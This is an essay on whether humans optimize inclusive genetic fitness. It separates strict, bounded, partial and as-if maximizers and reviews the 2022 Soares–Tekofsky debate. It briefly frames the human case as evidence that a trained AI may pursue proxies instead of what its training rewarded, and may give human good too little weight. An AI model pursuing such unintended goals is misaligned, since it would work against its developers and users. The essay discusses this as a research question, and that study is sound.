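# Are Humans Optimizers of Inclusive Genetic Fitness? Optimizing in Degrees and Maximizing in the Strict Sense

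## What inclusive genetic fitness is, and five things "optimizing" it can mean

Evolutionary biologists use inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) to measure how much an individual contributes to the genes of later generations, both by having offspring and by helping relatives have them. Natural selection shaped human bodies and minds through differences in IGF, yet people routinely do things that lower their own. Some writers conclude that humans optimize their fitness badly, while others conclude that humans don't optimize it at all.

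A couple who want children have two, love them, and decide not to have more. They are healthy and could raise four without putting any of the children at risk, but they want to sleep at night, keep both their jobs and go on holiday now and then. Two observers who agree on every fact about the couple can still disagree about whether they optimize fitness. One says that they do so imperfectly, since they put considerable effort into raising two children. The other says that people who forgo two more children for the sake of sleep and holidays are not optimizing fitness in any meaningful sense.

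The question came up in writing on AI because some writers take the human case as evidence that a trained system may end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Developers train AI systems by a process somewhat like selection, keeping the changes that raise a score. The AI-safety researcher Nate Soares used the human case as such evidence in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). Shoshannah Tekofsky replied in *Some humans are fitness maximizers* (2022) that some people do optimize for IGF, but she later withdrew that claim.

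### From fitness to inclusive fitness

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ genetically in ways that affect how many offspring they leave. A gene variant whose carriers leave more offspring than non-carriers do will be more common in the next generation. Over thousands of generations, this process builds traits such as eyes and appetites.

Fitness in the simplest sense is the number of offspring an individual leaves. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton, who introduced the idea of inclusive fitness, counted adult offspring, so a parent who has six babies and loses five has done worse than one who has two and raises both. This is why it matters that the couple could have raised four safely.

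Counting only an individual's own offspring leaves much animal behaviour unexplained. A bird that calls out when it sees a hawk, for example, helps its neighbours but makes itself easier to find. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, observed that the mathematical models of his day could explain almost no traits that on average harm the individuals who have them, apart from the sacrifices of parents. He also saw that a mother is as closely related to her full brother as to her child. If she carries a certain gene, each of them has a one-half chance of having a copy.

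Relatedness, written *r*, is the share of genes that two individuals have in common by descent from the same ancestors, beyond what any two members of the population share. A mother passes half of her genes to each child, so *r* between them is 1/2. It is also 1/2 between full siblings, because the parent who gave a woman a particular gene had an even chance of giving her brother the same one. Her brother passes half of his genes to his daughter, so *r* between the woman and her niece is 1/4. The woman's own child inherits half of her genes, so *r* between that child and the niece is 1/8, as it is for first cousins generally.

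Although all humans have nearly identical DNA, a stranger's child counts for far less than one's own, because *r* measures only genetic similarity above the population average. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, set *r* at 1 between an individual and itself and at 0 between an individual and a randomly chosen member of the population. A gene that everybody carries will be exactly as common in the next generation whoever reproduces. Hamilton's derivation splits the effect of any act on a relative's reproduction into two parts. A fraction *r* of the effect goes to copies of the actor's own genes. The remaining 1 − *r* goes to genes in the proportions in which the population already has them, so it can change the speed of selection but not its direction.

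From here it is a short step to Hamilton's rule, which gives the condition for a gene for helping to spread:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Suppose a woman forgoes one child in order to help her sister, who then raises three more children than she otherwise would have. The benefit, discounted by relatedness, is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. That exceeds the cost of 1, and a gene that disposes people to such help will spread. If the sister gains only one child, the benefit is 0.5 and the gene will dwindle. A first cousin would have to gain more than eight. (One can also count the nieces directly. Three nieces at 1/4 each make 3/4, against 1/2 for the child the woman did not have, which gives the same verdict with every number halved.)

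*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) tested Hamilton's rule on small birds that feed chicks other than their own, and found that the cost to helpers is reduced survival. Testing the rule this way doesn't require assuming that the birds know what *r* is.

### Which offspring count

Hamilton defined inclusive fitness as the number of adult offspring an individual has, minus the part due to help or harm from its social surroundings, plus the individual's effects on the number of offspring others have, each multiplied by the relevant *r*.

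The subtraction is easy to forget. Without it, the sister in the example counts her three extra children in full, and the woman who helped her counts them again at the discounted rate. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) shows how this double counting misleads. For a gene that makes full siblings help each other, it implies that the gene spreads whenever *b* exceeds *c*, when in fact half of *b* has to exceed *c*. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 2, the faulty sum is +1, which implies that the gene will spread, but the correct sum is −0.5, which means that selection would remove it.

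According to Wild and West, the subtraction covers only social effects that depart from the population average. Ordinary help belongs to the baseline, so human parents still get credit for their children even though hardly anyone raises a child alone. Wild and West use this point to answer an objection from the biologist Lutz Fromhage and his colleagues. In the objection, a father on a shore can save only one of his two drowning children, and he had other people's help in producing one of them. If that child did not count towards his inclusive fitness, he ought to save the other, which is absurd. Wild and West reply that the two children count the same because the help was ordinary.

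An individual can maximize only what it controls, as Wild and West point out, and it does not control how much its relatives help it. Once the effects of that help are subtracted, its IGF varies only with its own acts, so a person could at least try to maximize it, whether or not anyone does.

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, notes that this bookkeeping works only if each individual's reproductive success divides into a sum of parts, with one actor responsible for each part. Two hunters who together catch more than twice what one would catch alone break this condition, because it is unclear which of them to credit with the surplus. Birch thinks the assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in any real population, though they hold approximately under a certain kind of weak selection. This limit doesn't seem to affect the example of the couple with two children.

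### Why a drive evolved, and what a person wants

In Hamilton's model, organisms evolve so that each one "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". In the companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), he wrote that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to how closely related they are. In both phrases, Hamilton was careful to describe only how the behaviour looks from the outside, leaving open what goes on in the animal.

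Biologists' standard terms for part of this distinction are "ultimate" and "proximate". In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) call an explanation ultimate if it concerns why a behaviour exists and proximate if it concerns how the behaviour works. One of their examples is infant crying, which the commentary *The Last Word On Ultimate Explanations?* also discusses. The ultimate explanation is that crying signals the infant's needs, while a proximate explanation would deal with hunger, nerves and lungs.

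Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, argues that the terms "proximate" and "ultimate" conflate two contrasts, one between immediate and historical causes and one between mechanism and function, and recommends giving up "ultimate cause" altogether. In the question about humans, "ultimate cause" can also mislead because it sounds like "ultimate goal", as if fitness were what the infant really wanted. It is safer to ask separately why a drive evolved and what the person who has it wants.

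Parental love is a good case for keeping the questions apart. It presumably evolved because ancestors who felt it raised more of their children to adulthood. When one of the children has a fever, the couple want the child to get better. They want this for its own sake, which makes it a final aim. One reader of Tekofsky's essay granted that evolution produced such care for reasons of fitness, but added that this "doesn't make them your reasons".

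Sexual pleasure is an even clearer example. For most of human history, seeking it led to offspring. With contraception it mostly does not, but people still seek it. A *proxy* is something an agent pursues that tended to raise fitness in past environments but is not itself fitness. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls organisms in general *adaptation-executers*, meaning that they act on evolved drives and habits that served fitness in the past and do not calculate fitness.

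The evolutionary history of people's drives does not settle whether people want fitness. Someone could have drives that evolved because they raised fitness and also want fitness itself. To find out, one has to look at what people choose when the best option for fitness differs from the best option for its proxies.

### Five senses of "optimizing"

In the most demanding sense, someone who optimizes IGF is a *strict maximizer*, an agent that always takes an option with the highest expected IGF of all those open to it, whatever else it has to give up. ("Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability.) The couple are not strict maximizers, because they declined an option with higher expected IGF for the sake of sleep and holidays, and one such refusal is enough to rule them out. The second observer is therefore right in this sense. But if a third child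 would have left all three hungry, a strict maximizer might also have stopped at two, so a small family alone is little evidence that the parents are not strict maximizers.

A *bounded maximizer* has IGF as its only final aim but limited knowledge, skill or computing power. Nobody can work out the consequences of every option, so mistakes alone shouldn't disqualify someone. Whether the couple fit this description depends on why they stopped having children. If they had wrongly believed that a third child would ruin the prospects of the first two, they could be bounded maximizers who had made an error. We could test this by correcting the error and seeing whether they changed their plans. But the couple as described know they could raise four, and they stopped because of something else they want, so better information would not change their plans.

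The first observer probably has a *partial optimizer* in mind, an agent for whom IGF is one final aim among several, so that it trades fitness against other things. The couple gave up many evenings for two children and would not give up the rest for four, which fits this description but shows only that they want children. To be partial optimizers, they must also want fitness itself. It would help to know whether they would have minded adopting instead, and whether they care about having grandchildren. If only the company of children matters to them, they are trading a proxy for fitness against sleep, and IGF is not one of their aims. We can't tell from the story so far. I suspect that much of the observers' disagreement comes from overlooking this distinction, since "they want children" and "they want fitness" sound alike until we consider a case where only one is true.

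When biologists say that an animal maximizes fitness, they usually mean that it is an *as-if maximizer*, an agent that behaves as it would if it were maximizing fitness, even if it has no such aim. Birch's *Fitness maximization* describes how behavioural ecologists model organisms as if they were rational agents trying to maximize their fitness, without claiming that they literally are. The couple are not as-if maximizers, because a fitness maximizer in their position would have had more children. But if a third child would have endangered the other two, the same love of children and of sleep might have led them to the family size that was best for fitness, and they would then have counted as as-if maximizers without wanting anything different.

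Whether behaviour is optimal in this sense depends largely on what counts as an option. Birch's version compares an organism's behaviour with the alternatives that are biologically feasible for it. If the desires behind a behaviour also counted as limits on what the agent can do, any behaviour would be optimal, and the claim would have no content. For example, if the couple's wish for sleep were treated as a constraint, like the length of a pregnancy, two children would be the most they could manage.

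The last sense, *fitness success*, is the fitness an individual actually achieves, whatever their aims or options. For the couple, it consists of their two children and whatever difference they have made to their relatives' families. For selection, what matters is how this compares with the population average. Their result is good where most couples raise one child and poor where most raise five. A man who never wanted children but has four by accident may do better than either of them. A couple who badly wanted a large family but are infertile can add to their fitness only through their relatives.

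## Offers of surgery, pills and a genie: the exchange of 2022

Soares wrote *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* in October 2022 because people kept disputing his remark that humans do not maximize their inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), which he thought was obvious. He suspected that they were conflating several claims, so he separated three of them. One, which he hoped nobody would dispute, is that humans are not literally optimizing for IGF and "regularly trade other values off against IGF". Another is that an AI that cared about goodness only in the way people care about IGF would not bring about a good future. The last is that AI systems will not by default share the universe with people out of niceness. Someone can accept the claim about humans and reject both claims about AI, so it makes sense to examine the claim about humans alone.

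This modest claim is true of anyone who accepts lower expected IGF for the sake of something else, as the parents of two did. It does not settle whether such people want fitness at all.

### Two offers to refuse

Soares argued for the claim about humans from imaginary offers, in which he could fix the effect on fitness by stipulation.

In one offer, a stranger remarks that a mind so absorbed in visual beauty is inefficient at leaving descendants. The stranger proposes to replace the enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that serves the same function. According to Soares, that enjoyment served partly to make people settle in safe places with plenty of food. The module would find such places by calculation, taking more of the future into account than the evolved taste does. Soares says that he would refuse the operation.

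Soares adds that the surgeon also raises the patient's attractiveness to mates by exactly enough to cancel any loss from becoming indifferent to art. This rules out refusing on the grounds that such indifference would make it harder to find a partner. The patient must then choose between a gain in fitness and the enjoyment of beauty. Soares asks readers whether, when they protest, they are counting children, nephews and nieces or defending something they are attached to.

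In the other offer, the stranger kills you and uses your atoms to build something that spreads your particular genes as widely as those atoms allow. A strict maximizer should think this is about the best offer possible. Soares expects his readers to find it abhorrent.

Few people want to die, so a refusal here might reflect only the fear of death. Soares partly answers this by saying that he would leap at the same bargain if the replacement pursued his "coherent extrapolated volition", a term from writing on AI for roughly what a person would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. His objection, at least, seems to be to what he would be dying for. But the comparison is imperfect because he adds that he would expect such a successor to bring him back before long, which a successor devoted to his genes would have no reason to do. He doesn't say whether he would accept a successor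 that shared his values but could never revive him, which would be a fairer comparison.

In both offers, accepting is stipulated to have a higher expected IGF than refusing, so a person who believes this and still refuses is not a strict maximizer. They aren't a bounded maximizer either, because the stranger has already told them the result and they have nothing difficult to work out. They could still be a partial optimizer who gives fitness real weight but values beauty more than the gain, especially as Soares never says how large the gain is.

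Much depends on whether people believe the stipulation. *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), a chapter on human enhancement from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, develops a rule of thumb for judging when a medical intervention is likely to improve on what evolution produced, and it treats such cases as special. A fitness maximizer who had read it would at first doubt the surgeon's claim. Soares himself calls it a reasonable counterargument that no small change to human psychology would dramatically raise a person's IGF, since selection should already have made any such change.

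The commenter TurnTrout was not sure even of that. Selection may have no direct way of adjusting something as abstract as a person's readiness to cheat once they know what they stand to gain, so it could have missed small changes with large effects. But most people have not thought this through when they imagine the surgery. Some of those who say no are probably refusing because they imagine a surgeon who might make a mistake, although the one in the story is infallible.

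### "Mediocre IGF maximizers"

Tekofsky first replied in a comment under Soares's post. She knew people, most of them women, who made all their major decisions with the quality and quantity of their offspring in mind. A woman who waits for a fitter partner loses some of her fertile years, which Tekofsky counted as trading one part of fitness for another. She thought that many other drives serve fitness indirectly, and that those that no longer do were good guides until recently, as sexual desire was before contraception. She concluded that humans are "mediocre IGF maximizers in an environment that is changing unusually fast".

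A commenter called tailcalled pointed out that she had herself described these people as a small minority, which would mean that most humans are not maximizers. Rob Bensinger doubted that even the minority were, and asked whether happier and wealthier children really have more children. Wealthier countries tend to have lower birth rates, so the best policy for fitness might often be to have many poor children with few options. Even if that were false, he argued, parents maximizing IGF would find the idea strongly tempting, and it would be very weird for them to react with revulsion. He asked for cases where making children less happy or less stable would lead them to have more offspring. What parents do in such cases would show whether by "quality" they mean fitness or their children's happiness.

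Tekofsky granted that poorer parents tend to have more children. She suggested that richer parents may overestimate how much quality adds to fitness, which would make them bad optimizers, but still optimizers. Her defence covers parents who are honestly mistaken, since they would change their plans if they learned the facts, but it doesn't cover the parents Bensinger had in mind. People who recoil from having ten neglected children before asking whether it would raise their fitness do so because they care how their children's lives go, not because they are mistaken about fitness.

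### Pills, and a lover who cannot survive art

Tekofsky worked her reply out at greater length in the essay that now carries the word *Deprecated* in front of its title. She took an optimizer to be an agent that makes its best attempt at picking the best option, and she allowed that an agent can come nearer to this or fall further short of it. Someone who relies on proxies, or who sees the best option and fails to carry it out, would then be an optimizer of a mediocre sort. (In the comments she counted fear, for example, as a limit on the options a person has.)

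She objected that the brain surgery was vague and frightening, and that people rightly expect a stranger who offers it to cheat them. She replaced it with pills whose effects anyone can understand. One makes you crave and enjoy exactly the foods your body needs, and makes unhealthy food taste horrible. Another makes you recognize and enjoy surroundings that are good for your health. A third lets you suppress your dislike of an unhealthy home or workplace if you truly believe putting up with it gives you the best chance of finding a suitable partner. She thought most people would take at least one.

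People might well take these pills, but the food pill only changes which foods they enjoy, and the pill for healthy surroundings simply adds a pleasure. Accepting either requires too little sacrifice to show that fitness outweighs anything else they want. One reader of the essay would have taken the food pill to lose weight, save willpower and live longer, and reported not having thought about having more children. Even widespread acceptance is therefore weak evidence that people put fitness first. The pill for tolerating a bad home does require a sacrifice, but its reward is a partner, and people want partners for many reasons besides children.

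Tekofsky also designed pills that cost as much as the surgery. They remove all enjoyment of "frivolous" sensory experience, but one lets you detect any hidden illness in a prospective mate that could affect your offspring, and another lets you detect the exact harm that any environment would do to your health. She expected fewer people to take these and explained this in terms of fitness. Enjoyment regulates mood, and people with a steady mood cope better with adversity, so losing enjoyment also reduces fitness. She thought the trade would improve fitness only for someone who has a wide choice of mates and places to live, tends to choose rather badly, and has other ways of keeping in good spirits. When Soares asked what lies behind people's protests against the surgery, she again answered that it was emotional regulation.

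This is a good objection to a careless version of the surgery, but Soares specified that the module would serve every function the enjoyment had served. If steadying a person's mood was one of those functions, the module does that too, and to remove any doubt, one can stipulate that the patient will be exactly as cheerful and resilient as before. A person who still refuses can defend the refusal only by citing distrust of the surgeon.

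In the next offer, a genie has found you a perfect mate, but one with an exotic condition who will die in convulsions if ever exposed to fine art. Tekofsky claimed that the vast majority of people without a partner would want to meet this mate, and concluded that people do not care about fine art all that much.

She is probably right about art. But a perfect mate is also loving and good company, and people want love for its own sake. A better test of whether people maximize fitness would be for the genie to offer two mates, one a perfect companion who is infertile and the other barely tolerable but certain to give you six healthy children. A strict maximizer with no better way to have descendants would choose the second without hesitating. Hesitating would show that you also care about something other than fitness, and choosing the first would show that you care about it more.

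Nobody counted how many people would accept each offer, so the claims about "most people" are guesses. One reader declined the surgery, the pills and the genie, saying that all three words just mean "somehow" in these stories. For that reader, at least, fear of surgery was not the obstacle. Tekofsky replied that she was starting to suspect she had overestimated how many people would accept.

Tekofsky had the most trouble with the replacement offer. She wrote that she would not accept it and was "a bit of a mediocre IGF optimizer in that regard". She gave no fitness reason for refusing, and noted that this was when she realised she was confused about the definition. She then argued that if everyone who took the deal got 100 offspring, or even 10, their descendants would soon populate the world. That would follow if willingness to take the deal ran in families. Selection would then favour people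 who accepted, but Tekofsky had just said that she would refuse.

### Feeling like an optimizer

A heading in Tekofsky's essay says that we don't have to feel like optimizers to be optimizers. This is plainly true of as-if maximizers, which need no aims at all. A person can also want descendants without having a name for fitness. *Thou Art Godshatter*, which Tekofsky later credited with helping her understand the opposing argument, observes that no human being had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. But if feelings don't count, the case must rest entirely on behaviour that looks like a fitness maximizer's, and her own refusal of the replacement offer doesn't look like that.

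It is a little odd, then, that a feeling did so much to convince her. She explained in the comments that during her first pregnancy she went through a disorienting change and began to experience herself as a sort of intergenerational organism. Her own needs felt secondary to those of the bloodline. After that, the claim that humans do not optimize IGF seemed patently wrong to her.

A reader replied that an agent that really aimed at IGF would have cared in this way before the pregnancy, about one eighth as much for her cousins and one sixteenth as much for their children. Pregnancy would have given such an agent one more relative to look after, but not a new kind of concern. If something switched on, it looks much more like a mother's attachment to her child than a concern for IGF.

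This is a persuasive account of where the feeling came from, but it doesn't quite settle what Tekofsky has wanted since, because people can acquire an aim late, through hormones or anything else, and still hold it for its own sake. Her remark under Soares's post is better evidence of what she wants. She called herself fairly close to an IGF optimizer but said that she did not care about all her genes equally. She identified with a "strain" running through the generations, and she did not count her mediocre eyesight as part of it. A gene for poor eyesight counts as much toward IGF as any other, so she is describing love of a family line with certain qualities, which is a different aim even if it often leads to the same acts.

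### What she withdrew

Several readers disputed Tekofsky's argument. One said she had not shown that anyone comes close to maximizing IGF, even within the reasonable limits of human ability, and that her remarks about future generations described how evolution selects, not what people aim at. When she brought up a fertility doctor who had secretly used his own sperm, Gwern listed further things such doctors could easily have done but didn't. She later thanked Gwern for the comment.

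In a note at the top of the essay, Tekofsky says she no longer endorses its title or its point. She had been using a colloquial definition of "optimizer", combined with an internal sense of optimizing, while Soares meant the strict definition. She gives the example of a student who spends every waking moment on studying or self-care, except for one evening a week with a romantic partner. The student is optimizing for grades in the ordinary sense, but Tekofsky now understood an optimizer in mathematics or computer science to be something that picks the best option for its target regardless of other concerns. The weekly evening with the partner disqualifies the student under that definition.

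She withdrew the word, and with it the claim that Soares was wrong, but her observations about people still hold. The student cares more about grades than most students do, and some people give up careers that would not fit with a family or choose partners for their health and their promise as parents. Soares can accept this because he said only that people trade fitness for other things, and these people trade away less of it than others do. We still don't know whether any of them is a partial optimizer of IGF, since someone who wanted children but didn't care about IGF would give up a career for them too.

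She predicted that most people would be IGF optimizers within a few generations, because contraception has changed what selection acts on. When sexual desire reliably led to children, it did not matter much whether people also wanted them. Now people who want children, whatever their sex drive, leave more descendants, and if the wish is heritable it will spread. In a comment on Soares's post, tailcalled agreed that in the long run evolution should produce people who optimize IGF directly.

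The mechanism is sound, but it spreads a wish for children, which is another proxy. A reader of the essay doubted that selection could do much better, because IGF is an abstract quantity with strange implications, and evolution can no more build a desire for it into the brain than it can build in the rule for squaring a number. It can, however, make children like stacking objects, so that they learn for themselves how many rocks will cover the floor of a hut. Similarly, the reader suggested, selection might favour people who take readily to communities with large families, such as the Mormons or the Amish. Their descendants could all have eight children without any of them caring about genes.

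Timing is also a problem for the essay's forecast, which requires a constant environment. Tekofsky had said in her earlier comment that the environment would not stay constant at the present rate of technological progress.

### Would a fitness maximizer say yes?

Martin Randall, commenting under Soares's post, objected that the argument takes people's answers at face value. In the present culture, he wrote, saying you would have your enjoyment of beauty removed for the sake of fitness is generally bad for your fitness, so a real IGF optimizer would say no like everybody else. More generally, he held that you cannot find out what an intelligence is optimizing for by asking what it would do in counterfactual situations.

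Randall is talking about how giving the answer in real life affects the friends and possible partners who hear it. Soares's precaution about attractiveness does not address this, because it only cancels the effect that losing the enjoyment of art would have on mates within the story.

This could matter a lot. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95 in 100 people who are not fitness maximizers would refuse the surgery. If maximizers answered candidly and only 5 in 100 of them refused, a refusal would be 19 times as likely from a non-maximizer as from a maximizer, so it would be strong evidence that the person is not a maximizer. If 90 in 100 maximizers refused for the sake of appearances, the ratio would be only 95 to 90, and a refusal would be almost no evidence.

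Alex Flint agreed with Randall about public answers but replied that people can still ask themselves Soares's questions privately. Randall answered that Soares's title makes a general claim about humans, which nobody can support without reporting what they found by introspection, and that such reports are suspect for the reason already given. He thought private answers were suspect too, because people are not perfect liars, so someone with a disreputable aim may do best not to know about it. He admitted that this prediction is weaker, since it depends on how well people lie and how much self-deception harms them. He also expected people who were likely to discover something unacceptable in themselves to decline to look. He added that none of this is specific to fitness, because thinking and saying acceptable things is useful for almost any aim.

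Flint conceded that the pressure affects reflection as well as behaviour, but maintained that people can still find the courage to look directly at their own nature.

Courage is weak evidence against self-deception, since people who deceive themselves may also feel brave. But Randall's claim is too general. People can predict what they would do in imaginary situations well enough when they have no motive to mislead. For example, a commuter who says which bus she would take if her usual line closed is probably right. The objection therefore requires a motive for concealment, and that motive looks weak among these commenters. Tekofsky said in the same thread that she was close to being an IGF optimizer, and another commenter, PashaKamyshev, said that he would consider the surgery on certain terms. People who can say such things in public and argue for them at length are not under strong pressure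 to hide them.

PashaKamyshev wanted ten extra children with his current wife, painlessly, and enough resources to give them a good start. He thought the choice was easy if he lost only the experience of seeing beauty and none of his mental abilities. A strict maximizer would also want the resources and might have reasons to prefer the same wife, but would ask to avoid pain only where it did damage, and would accept fewer than ten extra children if the alternative were none. PashaKamyshev later named physical pain as the main thing that people trade against fitness. He called Soares's statement about such trades "sort of true", although he had begun by calling the denial that humans optimize IGF basically wrong.

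His own theory was that most people behave like satisficers, who seek enough of something and slow down once they have it, whereas maximizers would keep going. He suggested that these apparent satisficers may secretly be maximizers who have agreed to a truce. Under this truce, which would be civilization itself, everyone forgoes the more aggressive ways of spreading their genes because others punish those who don't. Tekofsky had made a similar point against Ben Pace, who argued that real maximizers would have seized on egg removal and surrogacy to have enormous numbers of children. She replied that any woman who tried it would face condemnation and perhaps legal action, and that her children might be shunned long after her death.

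Nobody in the thread responded to the truce argument, but there is an obvious objection. Fear of a backlash doesn't explain why a couple stop at two children when their neighbours would congratulate them on a third, though it may explain why few women try to have a thousand. Another commenter, cubefox, noted that politicians in developed countries have been trying to raise birth rates, and a government that wants more births is not enforcing an agreement to have few.

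PashaKamyshev had already suggested an answer. The modern environment differs so much from the ancestral one that the machinery for detecting breaches of the truce may be malfunctioning, so people unconsciously feel that having any children at all is a breach. With this addition, the theory that people are hidden fitness maximizers can accommodate any family size, including no children, whether or not people say they want fitness. Flint had complained in the same thread that there are "too many degrees of freedom" in explaining visible behaviour by values, so a person determined to see themselves as optimizing almost anything can do so. Randall made a similar complaint about the other side's picture of human motives as hundreds of small evolved values, which seemed to him flexible enough to predict anything.

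The hidden-maximizer theory can still be tested if its defenders give up some of this freedom. People can disapprove only of what they find out about. If people avoid open maximizing only to conceal their aim and escape punishment, they should pursue fitness harder when nobody is watching, and they should take any easy, private way of adding to their descendants as soon as they hear of it. Self-deception does not weaken this prediction, because even an aim that people hide from themselves must guide their behavior to count as an aim. A man who knows of such an opportunity and ignores it is evidence against the theory, whatever he says about surgery.

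The appeal to malfunctioning machinery would excuse him as well, but only by conceding that people governed by such machinery are adaptation-executers, as Soares's side had been saying. A mechanism that once kept people on good terms with their neighbours, and that now misfires and leaves them childless, is an evolved habit that doesn't fit the world they live in.

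## A weak chess program and a parent with two aims: the formal distinction

After Tekofsky's retraction, one of her readers wondered what counts as a maximizer. The reader imagined a chess program whose only aim is to win, and which later loses to a better program. In hindsight, the older program made moves that did not maximize its chances, so the reader asked whether it had been a maximizer of chess victories. The reader was inclined to say yes, at least for a person. A man of average intelligence who had stopped wanting anything except to reproduce might go about it inefficiently, but "his motivation is flawless".

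Now take a parent who wants to have children and also to play music. To keep the comparison simple, suppose that her aim in having children is IGF itself and that she never makes a mistake in planning her time. She still ends up with less fitness than she could have had, because she spends some of her time on music. This makes her a partial optimizer of fitness, whereas the chess program is a bounded maximizer of wins: it loses because it calculates badly, and a faster computer would help it.

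### Maximizing, satisficing and failing to compare

The *feasible set* contains the options an agent can take. An agent maximizes a quantity *f* over that set when it chooses an option *a* such that *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*) for every other option *b* in the set. For a chess player, the feasible set contains the legal moves, and *f* is the probability of winning. A player in a nearly lost position still maximizes by playing the best available move, even if that move has only a 2% chance of winning.

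In *constrained maximization*, limits such as time and money determine which options are in the set, and the agent's aims determine *f*. The economist Herbert Simon called behaviour "substantively rational" when it serves given goals within given limits.

The weak chess program does not meet this standard, because better legal moves were available. Simon doubted that people meet it either in complex situations. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* distinguished the whole set of alternatives from the smaller set that an organism considers. A program can choose the best of the moves it has examined and still lose to one that examined more. Simon tried a limited search on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for moves that led to a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations.

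Simon called a related way of choosing *satisficing*. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he explains that the agent forms an aspiration about how good an option it should find, searches, and takes the first option that meets the aspiration. His example in the earlier paper is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One could object that this person would surely rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon's first answer is that the offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller can want as much money as possible and still need a rule for when to stop waiting. Aspirations also rise when good offers are plentiful and fall when they are scarce, and Simon allowed that in the long run the result might equal optimal choice once we count the cost of searching.

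So a satisficer may have only one aim. Someone who wanted nothing but fitness might marry the first person who met a certain standard, because a longer search would use up fertile years. PashaKamyshev means something different when he suggests that most people are satisficers about fitness, because his satisficers slow down when they have enough. A bounded maximizer can stop searching because further search is likely to reduce its fitness overall, but it cannot treat two children as enough.

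The parent may also be unable to say whether a third child would be better or worse than ten years in an orchestra. The economist Amartya Sen (1997) deals with such choices in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other feasible option, and *maximal* if no feasible option is better. If the agent can compare every pair of options, the optimal and maximal options are the same. The usual illustration of the difference is a donkey that can't rank two haystacks. Neither haystack is optimal, because the donkey does not judge either to be at least as good as the other. Both are maximal, while starving between them is neither optimal nor maximal. Sen points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging, and then the most one can ask of them is a maximal option.

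Expected IGF is a single number, so for any two options, either one has more of it or they tie. A strict maximizer of IGF therefore never faces Sen's problem. If a person knows which of two options is better for her fitness and still can't decide, something other than fitness must matter to her.

Usage differs between fields, which explains some of the confusion in the 2022 exchange. Engineers call a procedure an optimizer if it looks for improvements, even when it settles on a solution that is best only among its near neighbours. Economists often say that a consumer maximizes, meaning that she chooses consistently according to her own preferences. The parent is a maximizer in this economic sense, and a small model shows what she maximizes.

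### Ten hours a week

Suppose she has ten free hours a week and spends *t* of them on things that raise her fitness and the rest on music. Her fitness is √*t* and her musical satisfaction is √(10 − *t*). The square roots build in diminishing returns: one hour brings one unit, but it takes four hours to get two units and nine to get three. She gives fitness a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and music the remaining weight, so she chooses *t* to make this sum as large as possible:

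*w*√*t* + (1 − *w*)√(10 − *t*)

At the best division, shifting a minute from one activity to the other gains her nothing. The last minute of each must therefore add equally to the sum, which gives *w*/(2√*t*) = (1 − *w*)/(2√(10 − *t*)). Squaring both sides and solving for *t* gives

*t* = 10*w*² / (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

The highest fitness open to her is √10, or about 3.16, which she would reach by giving up music altogether. Three different weights give these results:

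| Weight on fitness | Hours for fitness | Share of highest fitness | Share of highest musical satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.4 | 97% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 24% | 97% |

With diminishing returns, the first minutes spent on an aim achieve the most, so even a minor aim can be met to a fair degree. A parent who gives fitness a weight of only 0.2 spends about 35 minutes a week on it and still gets almost a quarter of what a strict maximizer would get.

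Without diminishing returns, every hour of either activity brings the same amount. The sum becomes *wt* + (1 − *w*)(10 − *t*), and each hour she moves from music to fitness changes it by 2*w* − 1. If *w* is 0.49, each of those hours lowers the sum by 0.02, so she spends no time on fitness and has none. If *w* is 0.51, each raises it by 0.02, so she spends all ten hours on fitness and has the maximum. Two parents who care about fitness almost equally now get completely different amounts of it.

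We therefore can't tell how much of something a person will bring about just from how much they care about it. We also need to know how much more of it each extra hour or pound would produce. This matters for Soares's claim about an AI that gives a small weight to human good, since such an AI may bring about a good deal of it or none.

The weights depend on the units in which we measure fitness and music. Suppose the model counts fitness in children, and take the parent with a weight of 0.5. If we count in tenths of a child instead, her fitness is 10√*t*, and each unit is worth a tenth as much to her. To describe the same preferences, we must now give fitness a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09, although she still spends five hours on it. We therefore learn nothing about her from a weight of one half until we fix both units. It would be clearer to ask how much music she would give up to have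 one more child.

The parent perfectly maximizes the weighted sum, while the weak chess program does not maximize its chance of winning. If we ask which of them is a maximizer without saying of what, the answer seems to be the parent, although she is the one with divided aims. We therefore need to specify the quantity when we call something a maximizer. The parent is a strict maximizer of the weighted sum and also a partial optimizer of fitness.

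The same point applies to scientific models of people. In *From fitness to utility*, Sterelny observes that economists and human behavioural ecologists use very similar formal machinery, but people maximize utility in the economists' models and fitness in the ecologists'. So even if people choose consistently, as though they were maximizing some quantity, that is no evidence that the quantity is fitness. Sterelny also warns that such models become empirically empty if we may put anything into a person's values. We can always invent a quantity that the person maximized, by setting it to 1 for whatever they did and 0 for everything else. To say something that could be false, we have to name the quantity before we look at the choice.

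### Bits of optimization

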